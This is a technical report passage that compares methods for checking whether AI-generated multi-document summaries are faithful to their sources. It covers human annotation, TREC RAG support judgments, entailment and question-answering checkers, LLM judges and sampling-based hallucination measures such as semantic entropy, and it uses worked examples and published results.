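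A simple safeguard is to show annotators the model's answer only after they have given their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this when labeling what short texts reveal about their speakers, and the model still helped find examples that people had overlooked. This saves less time than correcting a model's labels, since people still have to judge every claim, but it preserves an independent human answer.

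### What happened at TREC

NIST has already run a task similar to a factual stage. In TREC's track on retrieval-augmented generation, systems answer questions using passages from the web and cite passages for each sentence. NIST's judges then decide whether the cited passage supports the sentence fully, partially or not at all. They check only the first passage cited for each sentence, because checking up to 20 would have been too expensive.

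*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared these judgments with GPT-4o's for 45 submissions. The judges labeled 22 topics without seeing GPT-4o's labels and another 14 after seeing them. The kappas in the table were calculated from the published counts using the formula above.

| | From scratch | After seeing GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 6,742 | 4,165 |
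| Human and GPT-4o labels match | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| "No support" according to people | 35% | 31% |
| "No support" according to GPT-4o | 18% | 19% |

Anchoring probably explains some of the increase in agreement, but the two groups had different topics, and a difference in difficulty may also have contributed. The judges still chose "no support" much more often than GPT-4o did, so they were not simply copying the labels.

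To find out who was right, another person reexamined 537 cases where the judge and GPT-4o had disagreed. For the topics judged from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with NIST's judge in 31%. For the other topics, the figures were 52% and 37%. Thakur and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can be a reliable alternative to human judges. The evidence is fairly weak because it depends on one person's opinion, and that person disagreed with GPT-4o in almost half of the cases. The recheck also left out cases where the judge and GPT-4o had made the same mistake.

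GPT-4o and the judges both made recognizable errors. GPT-4o overlooked information at the end of a sentence, confused similar terms such as "police" and "security specialists", and chose "partial support" when a passage merely had the same theme. The judges overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of passages, though these were typically only 500 to 1,000 characters long. One judge found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19, although the passage gave those ages. At other times, judges found full support where there was none, perhaps because they relied on what they already knew. Similar mistakes would be likely in a test with 25 full articles per topic.

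Most disagreements involved partial support. Splitting sentences into claims would remove many of these cases, because annotators could label the supported and unsupported parts separately.

The people and GPT-4o ranked the submissions similarly despite their many disagreements. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.79. But GPT-4o gave higher scores. On the topics judged from scratch, its average was 0.64 and the people's was 0.53, counting full support as 1 and partial support as 0.5. A model may therefore rank generators well enough but still give a misleading error rate.

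Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, found a similar result in the 2025 round with an open model, GPT-OSS 120B. Its ranking of submissions was close to that of NIST's judges, but scores for individual topics varied much more. The paper recommends the model as a substitute for people when comparing whole submissions, but it would be much riskier to use for a single topic or summary.

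Another 2025 track, RAGTIME, asked systems to write reports based on documents in several languages. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) says the organizers collected human annotations for the short reports without help from a language model, to avoid bias, and then used them as the basis for an automatic evaluation of the long reports. A factual stage could divide the work similarly. People would label a random sample of claims from every generator before seeing a model's answers, and the model would label the rest. The sample would then show how far the model's error rates could be trusted.

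## Checking summaries automatically against documents

For NIST's pilot, Iyer and colleagues listed BLEU, METEOR, chrF, BERTScore, SummaQA, SUPERT and BLANC as automatic measures of summary quality, along with simple statistics such as length and repetition. They planned to score generators with some of these and to test whether a combination could distinguish AI summaries from human ones. None of the measures tests whether the source documents support a particular claim, so none could serve as the checker in a factual stage, although some come closer than others.

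### Why word overlap misses errors

BLEU and METEOR come from machine translation and compare a text with a human-written reference. BLEU calculates the share of the text's words and short word sequences that also occur in the reference. If the reference is "sales rose 12%", two of the three words in the false summary "sales fell 12%" match, but only two of the four words in the correct summary "sales increased by 12%" do. The false summary therefore scores higher on single words.

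BLEU also counts pairs of words, and neither summary shares a pair with the reference. But counting pairs does little to catch errors in longer sentences. If the reference is "Sales rose 12% in the third quarter, the company said", changing "rose" to "fell" leaves nine of the ten words and seven of the nine pairs intact. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) point out in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* that the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving nearly all its word pairs unchanged.

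METEOR also matches synonyms and words with the same stem, so it can match "increased" with "rose" and score the correct summary higher. The false summary still gets credit for "sales" and "12%". BERTScore compares words by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model calculates for each word in its context. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "rose" and "fell", tend to have similar embeddings, so BERTScore may give partial credit for the wrong word.

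SUPERT, BLANC and SummaQA come closer because they use the source documents and need no human summary. SUPERT selects important sentences from the documents and measures how closely the summary matches them in meaning, so it shares BERTScore's weakness. BLANC hides words in the documents and measures how much better a language model can guess them after reading the summary. If a document says "Sales rose 12%", a summary that wrongly says "Sales fell 12%" would still help the model guess "12%" and would mislead it only about "rose".

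SummaQA probably comes closest to checking a summary against its documents. It uses questions generated from the documents and tests whether the summary answers them correctly. If a summary reports a 12% rise as a 12% fall, a question about the size of the change would miss the error, but one about its direction would reveal it. Questions drawn from the documents never cover details that the summarizer invented, so SummaQA measures coverage more than faithfulness.

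Wang and colleagues compared several measures with people's judgments of whether summaries were correct. For 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the correlation was 0.30 for the best version of BLEU, 0.28 for BERTScore and 0.27 for METEOR, where 1 would be perfect. For 239 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, the correlation fell to 0.12 for BLEU, 0.03 for BERTScore and 0.10 for METEOR.

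### An example with two articles

Checkers that look for errors directly work in several ways. *Trust but Verify*, a survey of over 40 studies by Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), groups the automatic ones into methods based on entailment, question answering, graphs and language models. Many checkers also split the summary into claims first. An invented example shows how the main approaches differ. Suppose a generator has two short articles about bicycle makers:

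> Article 1: Alder's bicycle sales rose 12% last year, to 560,000. The company did not close any factories.
>
> Article 2: Birch sold 480,000 bicycles last year. The company closed a factory in May.

It writes this summary: "Alder's sales fell 12% last year. The company closed a factory. Alder sold more bicycles than Birch."

The first sentence gets the direction of the change wrong. The second either drops a "not" or confuses Alder with Birch. The third is correct, but a checker needs both articles to confirm it.

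### Entailment

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers usually train these models on pairs of single sentences, which makes them less reliable on whole documents. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a model assigned a probability of 0.91 that an article implied a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the last sentence.

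They solved this by comparing every source sentence with every summary sentence. The table shows this comparison for the bicycle summary, with illustrative probabilities of support.

| Sentence in the articles | Alder's sales fell 12% last year. | The company closed a factory. | Alder sold more bicycles than Birch. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's bicycle sales rose 12% last year, to 560,000. | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
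| The company did not close any factories. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Birch sold 480,000 bicycles last year. | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| The company closed a factory in May. | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Highest score | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The simpler version of SummaC averages the highest score from each column, which gives 0.36 here. The low average is appropriate for a summary with two errors, but two of the three sentence scores are misleading. The checker catches the false sales figure. However, it accepts the factory closure because "the company" in Article 2 looks the same as "the company" in the summary, and it rejects the correct comparison because no single source sentence supports it.

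Larger passages can help with claims that combine neighboring sentences. Laban and colleagues tried whole texts, paragraphs, sentence pairs and single sentences, and generally got the best results with single sentences and pairs. None of these passage sizes would bring together facts from two distant articles.

Taking only the highest score also means that one mistake by the entailment model can change the result. A second version of SummaC therefore counts how many source sentences fall into each of 50 score ranges and learns how to turn these counts into one score. This version was more accurate on the paper's test sets, but its low scores are harder to trace to a cause.

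Averaging sentence scores can also hide an error in a longer summary. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the average is 0.89. Using the lowest score instead would expose the bad sentence, but a single correct sentence that the model underrates, such as the comparison between Alder and Birch, would give the whole summary a low score. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (2023) favors the average for this reason. A factual stage can avoid the choice by keeping a separate result for every claim.

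AlignScore, another checker from 2023, also scores each summary sentence against its best-matching passage and averages the scores. Its passages are longer than a sentence, and its developers trained it on 4.7 million examples from many language tasks. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a checker that needed only about 35,000 examples, because many of them targeted specific weaknesses. For some, GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that supported a fact only when combined, then a document that included both. A second document left out one of the sentences, so it no longer supported the fact. Training on both versions teaches a model to look for all the necessary evidence.

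MiniCheck checks each claim against a whole document and can combine evidence from different sentences. With several documents, it normally checks each one separately and accepts the claim if any document supports it. It would therefore still reject the comparison between Alder and Birch unless someone joined the two articles into one input. It would also still accept the claim about the factory closure unless someone first changed "the company" to "Alder". The test sets in *MiniCheck* contain no claims that require evidence from several documents, so they do not show how well joining documents works.

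MiniCheck's main advantage is its low price. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 in computing time, compared with $107 for GPT-4 at the time. However, MiniCheck returns only "supported" or "unsupported", so a factual stage would need another step to separate contradictions from claims that the documents don't mention.

### Questions and answers

A question should have the same answer in a summary as in its source. Wang and colleagues introduced QAGS to score summaries on this basis. It picks out names and other noun phrases in the summary, and a model writes a question that each one answers. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the average word overlap between the two sets of answers. Unlike SummaQA, QAGS bases its questions on the summary, so they can cover details that are missing from the source.

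In one example, the summary of a rugby match report credited Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season, but the player in the article was Joel Moon. Given the question of who scored their first try of the season, the model output "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article. Comparing the two answers shows both the error and its correction, which a single entailment score cannot do.

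The method is much weaker when the error is in a verb, because the wrong verb becomes part of the question. The table shows questions a checker might generate about the bicycle summary.

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the articles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did Alder's sales fall? | 12% | 12%, or no answer | Error missed, or caught if there is no answer |
| What did the company close? | A factory | A factory | Error missed |
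| Who sold more bicycles than Birch? | Alder | Alder, or no answer | Correct claim accepted, or wrongly rejected |

The first question assumes that sales fell. A weaker model will return the article's "12%", while a better one will mark the question as unanswerable. The rugby example has the same problem. According to the article, Leeds had extended an unbeaten run to six matches. The generated question was how many matches they had won, and the model answered "six matches" from both texts, even though an unbeaten run can include draws.

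*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined each part of this process: selecting answers, writing questions, answering them and comparing the results. Its method gives a question zero points if it cannot be answered from the source, which would catch the false fall in sales if the model detected the false assumption. Some questions have no answer because they are badly written, so the method first discards any that cannot be answered from the summary itself. To compare answers, it replaces word overlap with a model trained on people's judgments of whether two answers agree.

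Fabbri and colleagues compare the two approaches on a summary that says the Knicks beat the Bucks, when the article says they beat the Rockets. Entailment gives the summary a support score of 0.08. Question answering also gives it a low score, but unlike entailment it shows that the team is wrong, because the answer to "Whom did the Knicks beat?" is "the Rockets" in the article and "the Bucks" in the summary. Since the two methods provided complementary information, the researchers combined them and got better results than with either alone.

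Checking summaries by question answering takes several models and many questions. QAGS keeps 20 questions per summary. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, its correlation with human judgments was 0.55 with 20 questions and 0.42 with five. Laban and colleagues timed two other question-answering methods at 23 and 34 documents per minute on one graphics processor, compared with about 430 for SummaC.

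### Claims and retrieved evidence

Splitting a summary into claims can isolate the faulty part of a sentence. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a summary saying that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source interview, the expert disagreed about labor but agreed about weather. The sentence contains four claims, and only the claim that experts disagree about weather is unsupported.

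FActScore, introduced in 2023, combines splitting with retrieval, which means searching a collection for relevant passages. A language model divides a text into claims, a search finds passages from Wikipedia or another collection for each claim, and a language model decides whether they support it. For a text *y* with a set of claims *A*, the score is

FActScore(*y*) = (1/|*A*|) Σ *s*(*a*), summed over all claims *a* in *A*

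where |*A*| is the number of claims, and *s*(*a*) is 1 if the collection supports claim *a* and 0 otherwise. A generator's score is the average over its texts. For the bicycle summary, the correct score is 1/3. If the checker takes "the company" to mean Birch, the score rises to 2/3.

Each claim should therefore include its context. The second claim should read "Alder closed a factory last year", with the name and the year restored from the sentence before. *MiniCheck* tested such rewriting on seven sets of texts. It changed between 11% and 57% of the claims but did not improve average accuracy, perhaps because the accompanying documents usually made the context clear. The context is less likely to be clear with 25 articles that mention many similar companies, people and dates, and a search for "the company closed a factory" is unlikely to find the right passage.

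Splitting can also remove the relation between two facts. "Sales rose because Birch closed a factory" might become "sales rose" and "Birch closed a factory". The articles support both claims, but neither article mentions a cause. The instructions for splitting should therefore keep causes, conditions and expressions of doubt inside the claim.

Checking every claim against every document takes many comparisons. According to *MiniCheck*, biographies of 110 to 150 words in the FActScore tests contained 26 to 41 claims, so checking each claim against five documents took 130 to 205 comparisons. At the same density, a 250-word summary would contain about 60 to 70 claims, roughly four times the 15 assumed in the earlier estimate of annotation costs. *MiniCheck* also found that splitting each sentence into claims before checking it doubled GPT-4's cost, from $107 to $212, and hardly changed its accuracy.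 For a capable model, the main benefit of splitting is therefore knowing which claim is wrong.

SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact extend this approach from Wikipedia to the web. SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, then has a language model run several searches before deciding whether the claim is supported. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, so it skips opinions and advice. FaStFact saves searches by accepting a model's own judgment when the model is confident, and reads full web pages for the remaining claims. These methods are suited to testing factuality. To test faithfulness, the search should cover only the source articles, and FaStFact's shortcut would be a mistake because a model may be confident about a true fact that none of the articles contains.

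### Decomposed entailment in 2026

Using a language model to make hundreds of comparisons takes a lot of computation. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) uses a language model only to split the summary into claims, then checks the claims with a 435-million-parameter entailment model. Both models fit on a consumer graphics card.

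Their checker, HallDetect, divides the source text into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 passages of different lengths. For each claim, it finds the passage that supports the claim most strongly and, separately, the one that contradicts it most strongly:

score = highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

A clearly negative score indicates a contradiction, while a score near zero usually means that the source neither supports nor contradicts the claim. With illustrative probabilities, "Alder's sales fell 12%" might score 0.03 − 0.97 = −0.94. The ambiguous factory claim might score 0.95 − 0.96 = −0.01, because Article 2 supports it and Article 1 contradicts it. The comparison between Alder and Birch might score 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80, because the longest passage contains both articles. HallDetect could therefore classify all three sentences correctly,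 although it would get the factory claim right by only a very small margin.

The same subtraction would cause false alarms when sources conflict. Suppose an early article reports 40 injuries and a later one reports 45. If a summary says 45, the later article strongly supports that claim and the early one contradicts it equally strongly, so the claim's score is near zero and could be positive or negative. HallDetect classifies the whole summary as hallucinated if even one claim scores zero or less.

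If every claim has a positive score, HallDetect takes the geometric mean of the scores (the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores) and subtracts it from 1. It flags the summary if the result is above 0.5. With two claims at 0.9 and an invented one at 0.01, the result is 0.80, so HallDetect flags the summary. With 14 claims at 0.9 and one invented claim at 0.01, the result is only 0.33, and the summary passes. If that invented claim had scored slightly below zero, HallDetect would have flagged the summary. For summaries of this length, the scores for individual claims would be more useful than the combined score.

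Passage length is another obstacle. If 25 articles had 500 words each, the shortest of the 31 passages would have about 780 words, roughly as long as a whole article in the researchers' main test. Dividing each article separately would keep the passages short, but it would require up to 775 comparisons per claim and prevent the checker from combining evidence from two articles.

Oukelmoun and colleagues report that HallDetect found nearly all hallucinated summaries in that main test but also raised many false alarms. Their most common technical problem was pronouns separated from the names they referred to, which produced false contradictions. They had not yet compared HallDetect with MiniCheck, its closest competitor, or measured how much splitting claims and using passages of several lengths each contributed to the benefit.

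### Language models as judges

A language model can also do the whole check. The prompt contains the source documents, the summary or a list of its claims, and a rubric that defines each label. For a factual stage, the rubric might require the model to use only the articles, to choose "supported", "contradicted" or "not found", and to quote the sentences that justify its choice. With both bicycle articles in the prompt, a capable model can identify "the company" as Alder, detect the missing "not" and compare 560,000 with 480,000. No other method described here handles all three as easily.

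The wording of the prompt can greatly affect accuracy. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested the same models with different prompts in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Qwen-2.5 72B, an open model, averaged 67% accuracy on four test sets with one established prompt and 75% with another that asked it to reason step by step. GPT-4o's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the two prompts.

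In the same study, checking each claim separately instead of the whole summary raised the average accuracy of four of the seven specialized checkers, including the larger version of AlignScore and the smaller of two versions of MiniCheck. GPT-4o did slightly better with whole summaries, but its prompt for checking claims was different, which may explain part of the gap.

Tamber and colleagues then introduced FaithJudge, a method that shows the judge other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. Each annotation includes the exact hallucinated words, the relevant part of the source and a label. The label is "unwanted" if the content is contradictory or unsupported, "benign" if it is true but missing from the article, and "questionable" if the classification is unclear.

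An earlier summary of the bicycle articles might have said that Alder "shut a plant", with a note that the plant belonged to Birch. A judge given this note is much more likely to catch the same confusion in a new summary. Such notes help less with errors that no earlier generator made.

The researchers used 75 articles with ten annotated summaries each, and gave the judge model nine of an article's summaries as examples when it assessed the tenth. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with the human labels considerably more often with these examples than without them, and it caught more hallucinations as the number of examples grew. It still missed some, and it accepted 50 of 84 summaries whose worst problem was a benign addition, so it could not be relied on to label true additions in a factual stage that counts them separately.

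FaithJudge requires considerable human annotation. Nine annotated summaries for each of 45 topics would make 405 summaries, which would take 405 hours at the rates in the earlier annotation estimate. Having people check every summary from ten generators would take 450 hours, so FaithJudge would save little time in a first round. It would save more time if NIST tested many more generators on the same topics, but then the topics would have to remain secret.

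### What a judge's score leaves out

A judge model may hold more information about a summary than its score conveys. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the source. They recorded each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, just before it gave its rating.

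They used a sparse autoencoder to break these activations into simpler features, and kept a few dozen that appeared disproportionately with summaries experts had rated well or badly. For each quality, they trained a simple statistical model, called a probe, to predict the experts' ratings from these features. They used 1,280 summaries for training and the other 320 for testing. In seven of eight comparisons, the probes' predictions matched the experts' ratings more closely than the judges' own scores did. The largest gain was for fluency, where the judges' scores had tended to disagree with the experts'.

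The evidence is mixed for consistency, the quality that matters most here. The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judge | Reported consistency score | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The probes had an advantage because they learned from expert ratings, while the judges had no examples. Haldar and colleagues applied a similar statistical adjustment for fluency to the judges' scores, and the probe still did better. But the summaries came from older systems, and the same article could appear in both the training and the test data. A correlation also does not show that a judge uses these features to produce a rating.

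NIST could train a probe on its own human-labeled sample if it used a model whose activations it could access. The probe would give each summary a single score without identifying which claim was wrong, so it would be most useful for choosing which summaries people should check first.

### Which method suits summaries of 25 articles?

| Method | What it needs | Cost | What it catches best | What it tends to miss |
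|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | An entailment model | Very low | Contradictions of a single sentence, including negation | Facts that combine sentences, unclear references |
| MiniCheck | A small trained checker | Very low | Unsupported details, with evidence from several sentences | Facts that combine articles, unless someone joins them |
| QAGS and QAFactEval | Models to write and answer questions | Moderate, and slow | Wrong names and numbers | Wrong verbs, lost negation |
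| FActScore | A language model and a search system | High, with hundreds of checks per summary | One wrong detail in a long sentence | Claims without context, evidence the search does not find |
| HallDetect | A small language model and an entailment model | Low, with up to 31 comparisons per claim | Clear contradictions | Invented details in long summaries; it also gives false alarms when sources conflict |
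| Language-model judge | A capable model and a rubric | High for long inputs | Facts that combine articles, comparisons of numbers | True additions, evidence deep in a long text |
| FaithJudge | A judge and annotated summaries of the same documents | High, mostly for people's time | Errors like those in the examples | Unfamiliar errors, true additions |

A language-model judge that checks one claim at a time best suits the pilot's task. The 25 articles, at 500 words each, total about 12,500 words, which current models can read in a single prompt, so the judge can combine evidence from several articles without relying on a search to find the right ones. Each claim should include its names, dates and conditions, and each article should keep its date and publisher. The judge should quote supporting and contradicting passages separately, so that a conflict between two newspapers is not automatically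 counted as the generator's error.

MiniCheck would make a useful second checker because it works differently and costs almost nothing. Checking the 6,750 claims in the earlier estimate against 25 articles each would take 168,750 comparisons. If the articles were about as long as the documents in MiniCheck's tests, these comparisons would cost roughly $3 with MiniCheck and about $1,400 with GPT-4 at its 2024 price. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of 450 hours of human work, so NIST need not choose its main checker by price.

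A claim that the judge accepts and MiniCheck rejects may well combine information from several articles, and a person can confirm this quickly from the passages the judge quoted. When MiniCheck accepts a claim that the judge rejects, the most likely causes are missing context, a conflict between sources or evidence that the judge missed. NIST should also use the same version of both models throughout the evaluation. This is easy with MiniCheck, which anyone can download, but a commercial model may change or disappear between rounds, which would make scores from different rounds incomparable.

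## Finding confabulation by sampling repeatedly

SummaC, MiniCheck and similar checkers compare a summary with its source documents. Other methods need only the model that wrote the summary. An evaluator repeats the request several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and checks which details change. Facts that the model learned well in training tend to recur in every run, whereas guesses often vary. For example, a model with no information about an old bridge may write that it closed in 2019 in one run and in 2017 in the next.

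Farquhar and colleagues at OATML developed this idea into a measure called semantic entropy, which they published in *Nature* in 2024. It is meant to detect confabulations, which they define narrowly as errors that change from run to run.

### How semantic entropy works

Comparing the exact wording of answers would exaggerate the variation, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. The method therefore groups answers by meaning:

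1. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten.
2. An entailment model or a language model compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group. The answer joins a group if each of the two implies the other in the context of the question. Otherwise it starts a new group.
3. The evaluator calculates the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*), summed over all groups *c*

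Here *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. This "discrete" version needs only the text of the answers. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, and the two perform similarly.

Suppose a model states ten times when the old bridge closed. Six answers say 2019, three say 2017 and one says 2021. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

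where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If all ten differ, it reaches its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30. The result describes the question, not any one answer, so a value of 0.90 casts doubt on the correct year as much as on the wrong ones.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and school mathematics. Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790 for telling wrong answers from correct ones. The average was 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true after showing it the other samples, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

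### Turning claims into questions

Longer texts need another step because samples can differ in the topics they cover. If a model writes a biography twice, one version may describe the person's family and the other their career. This difference is not evidence of whether either version is accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the text into claims and had a language model write six questions that each claim might answer. The original model answered each question three times, in as few words as possible. They calculated the entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions. For the claim "The old bridge closed in 2019", one question might be "In what year did the old bridge close?" If two new answers are 2019 and one is 2017, the original claim joins the 2019 group, which then has three members to the other group's one, and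 the entropy for that question is about 0.56.

They tried this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Of the 150 claims, 45 were wrong. The method detected wrong claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of its failures came from poorly chosen questions, which sometimes missed the point of a claim.

### SelfCheckGPT

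*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) describes an earlier, simpler method that generates 20 further versions of a text and checks each sentence of the original against each version, without using questions or groups. The most accurate variant prompts a language model to answer whether each version supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's score. A sentence that gets 14 "no" answers and 6 "yes" answers scores 0.70.

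SelfCheckGPT tested five variants of its method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Annotators had found errors in 73% of the passages' 1,908 sentences. The paper also tested replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The table shows how closely each variant's scores for whole passages correlated with the annotators' scores.

| How the variant compares texts | With 20 samples | With the Wikipedia paragraph |
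|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Entailment model | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Rarest word in the sentence | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Questions and answers | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The two best variants improved when they had a reference text, even though it was a single paragraph that could not cover everything in the passages. A summary's source documents should be even more useful, because they should support everything a faithful summary says. The rarest-word variant did badly with the paragraph because it needs more text to estimate how common each word is.

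### Repeated errors and harmless variation

Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, just like ten identical correct ones. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had four models answer trivia and science questions, and called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the wrong answer. For these errors, semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. The poor result follows largely from the definition, which includes only errors that showed no variation.

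More worryingly, they found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models. If this trend continues, sampling will detect a shrinking share of the errors that remain. However, different models seldom share these errors. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. A checker based on a different model from the generator is therefore more likely to detect them.

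Sampling can also raise false alarms. In the study by Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes answered "in 1998" and sometimes "on 1 October 1998". The second answer implies the first, but the first doesn't imply the second, so the method put them in different groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. For the biographies, the researchers used a looser rule, which treats two answers as equivalent if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. That rule would have put the two dates in the same group.

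Some questions also have several correct answers. Pawar and colleagues give the example of how many people sit on a criminal jury, where 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable because the number depends on the jurisdiction. News summaries have the same problem when sources conflict. If one article reports 40 injuries and another 45, a generator may alternate between the two, and an evaluator who saw only the samples would suspect confabulation.

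### Does sampling suit summaries?

The main evidence for semantic entropy comes from questions that models answered from memory. Some of the question sets included passages containing the answers, but Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages because the models made too few mistakes with them. A summarizer has its documents, and many of its errors are misreadings. An ambiguous passage can cause the same misreading every time. For example, a generator that confuses Alder with Birch because both articles use the phrase "the company" may do so in all ten runs. An invented cost of $12 million for the bridge is more likely to vary between runs, but a checker that reads the report can catch it from a single summary because the report gives no cost.

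Tests on summaries have been discouraging. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets. It used five samples per request and, in the main experiments, open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles from XSum.

| Method | What it uses | AUC, lowest and highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
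| Semantic entropy | Five samples | 0.52–0.56 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | Five samples | 0.59–0.70 |
| Perplexity | The probabilities of the words in one summary | 0.54–0.64 |
| Self-evaluation | The model's own judgment of whether its summary is true | 0.59–0.64 |
| PRISM | A classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.62–0.68 |

None of these methods is accurate enough to serve as the checker in a factual stage. The true figures may be somewhat better, because GPT-4o-mini labeled the summaries partly by comparing them with XSum's reference summaries, most of which contain unsupported content, and wrong labels usually pull AUC toward 0.5. But all the methods were scored against the same labels, so labeling errors do not explain why semantic entropy did worse than SelfCheckGPT.

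The more likely explanation is that whole summaries are hard to group. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, point out that long answers nearly always differ in some detail, so almost every answer forms its own group. With ten samples, the discrete entropy is close to 2.30 for good and bad summaries alike. Their alternative skips the grouping and measures how similar each answer is to the others, giving most weight to the most similar ones. It did clearly better than semantic entropy on two summarization datasets, but they tested it only on single sentences.

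A looser grouping rule causes the opposite problem. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, so nearly all their hallucinated financial summaries formed a single group. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.49 on the financial summaries, no better than guessing. A measure that kept the degrees of similarity reached 0.75, so the samples contained some useful variation. With GPT-4.1-mini, however, the same measure scored only 0.47. The texts contained deliberately confusing names and figures, so they imitate fairly well the misreadings that a test with 25 articles would produce.

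Turning claims into questions would avoid the grouping problem, but the evaluator must then decide whether the model sees the articles when it answers. If it does, the method becomes very similar to QAGS, which also compares answers from the source with the summary. It would also require a lot of computation. With six questions per claim and three answers per question, the 6,750 claims in the earlier annotation estimate would require 121,500 answers. With 12,500 words of articles in each prompt, the model would have to process about 1.5 billion words, 18 times as many as a judge that reads the articles once for each claim.

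If the model answers without seeing the articles, its answers show what it can recall from training. This could help with claims that annotators have marked "not found", since a model that gives the same year for the old bridge's closure in every run is less likely to be guessing. It could still be repeating a misconception, so annotators should use the result only to decide which claims to research first.

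### Cheaper signals

Fewer samples may be enough for some purposes. Manakul and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a Bayesian estimator of semantic entropy to reduce the number of samples needed. Other researchers avoid repeated sampling.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so every extra sample takes a lot of computation. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, look for signs of doubt in a single run. They count hedging expressions such as "perhaps" and divide by one plus the number of checking expressions such as "let me check". With six hedges and two checks, the ratio is 6/3 = 2. They then combine this ratio with the model's stated confidence in its answer. Across seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, the combined score had an average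 AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.741 for semantic entropy with ten samples, and took about a tenth of the computation. In the quarter of cases where the reasoning contained no hedging, the answer was correct 96% of the time.

This would be hard to apply to summaries. A multiple-choice question has one answer, but the reasoning behind a summary may cover dozens of claims, and a "perhaps" in it could refer to any of them. NIST's output format for generators also has no field for the reasoning.

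Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations from a model's activations as it generates text. On long texts by Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUC of 0.87, and a probe combined with small adjustments to the model reached 0.90. A version of semantic entropy adapted to long texts reached 0.71. Claude with web search provided the training labels. It found 81% of deliberately planted errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

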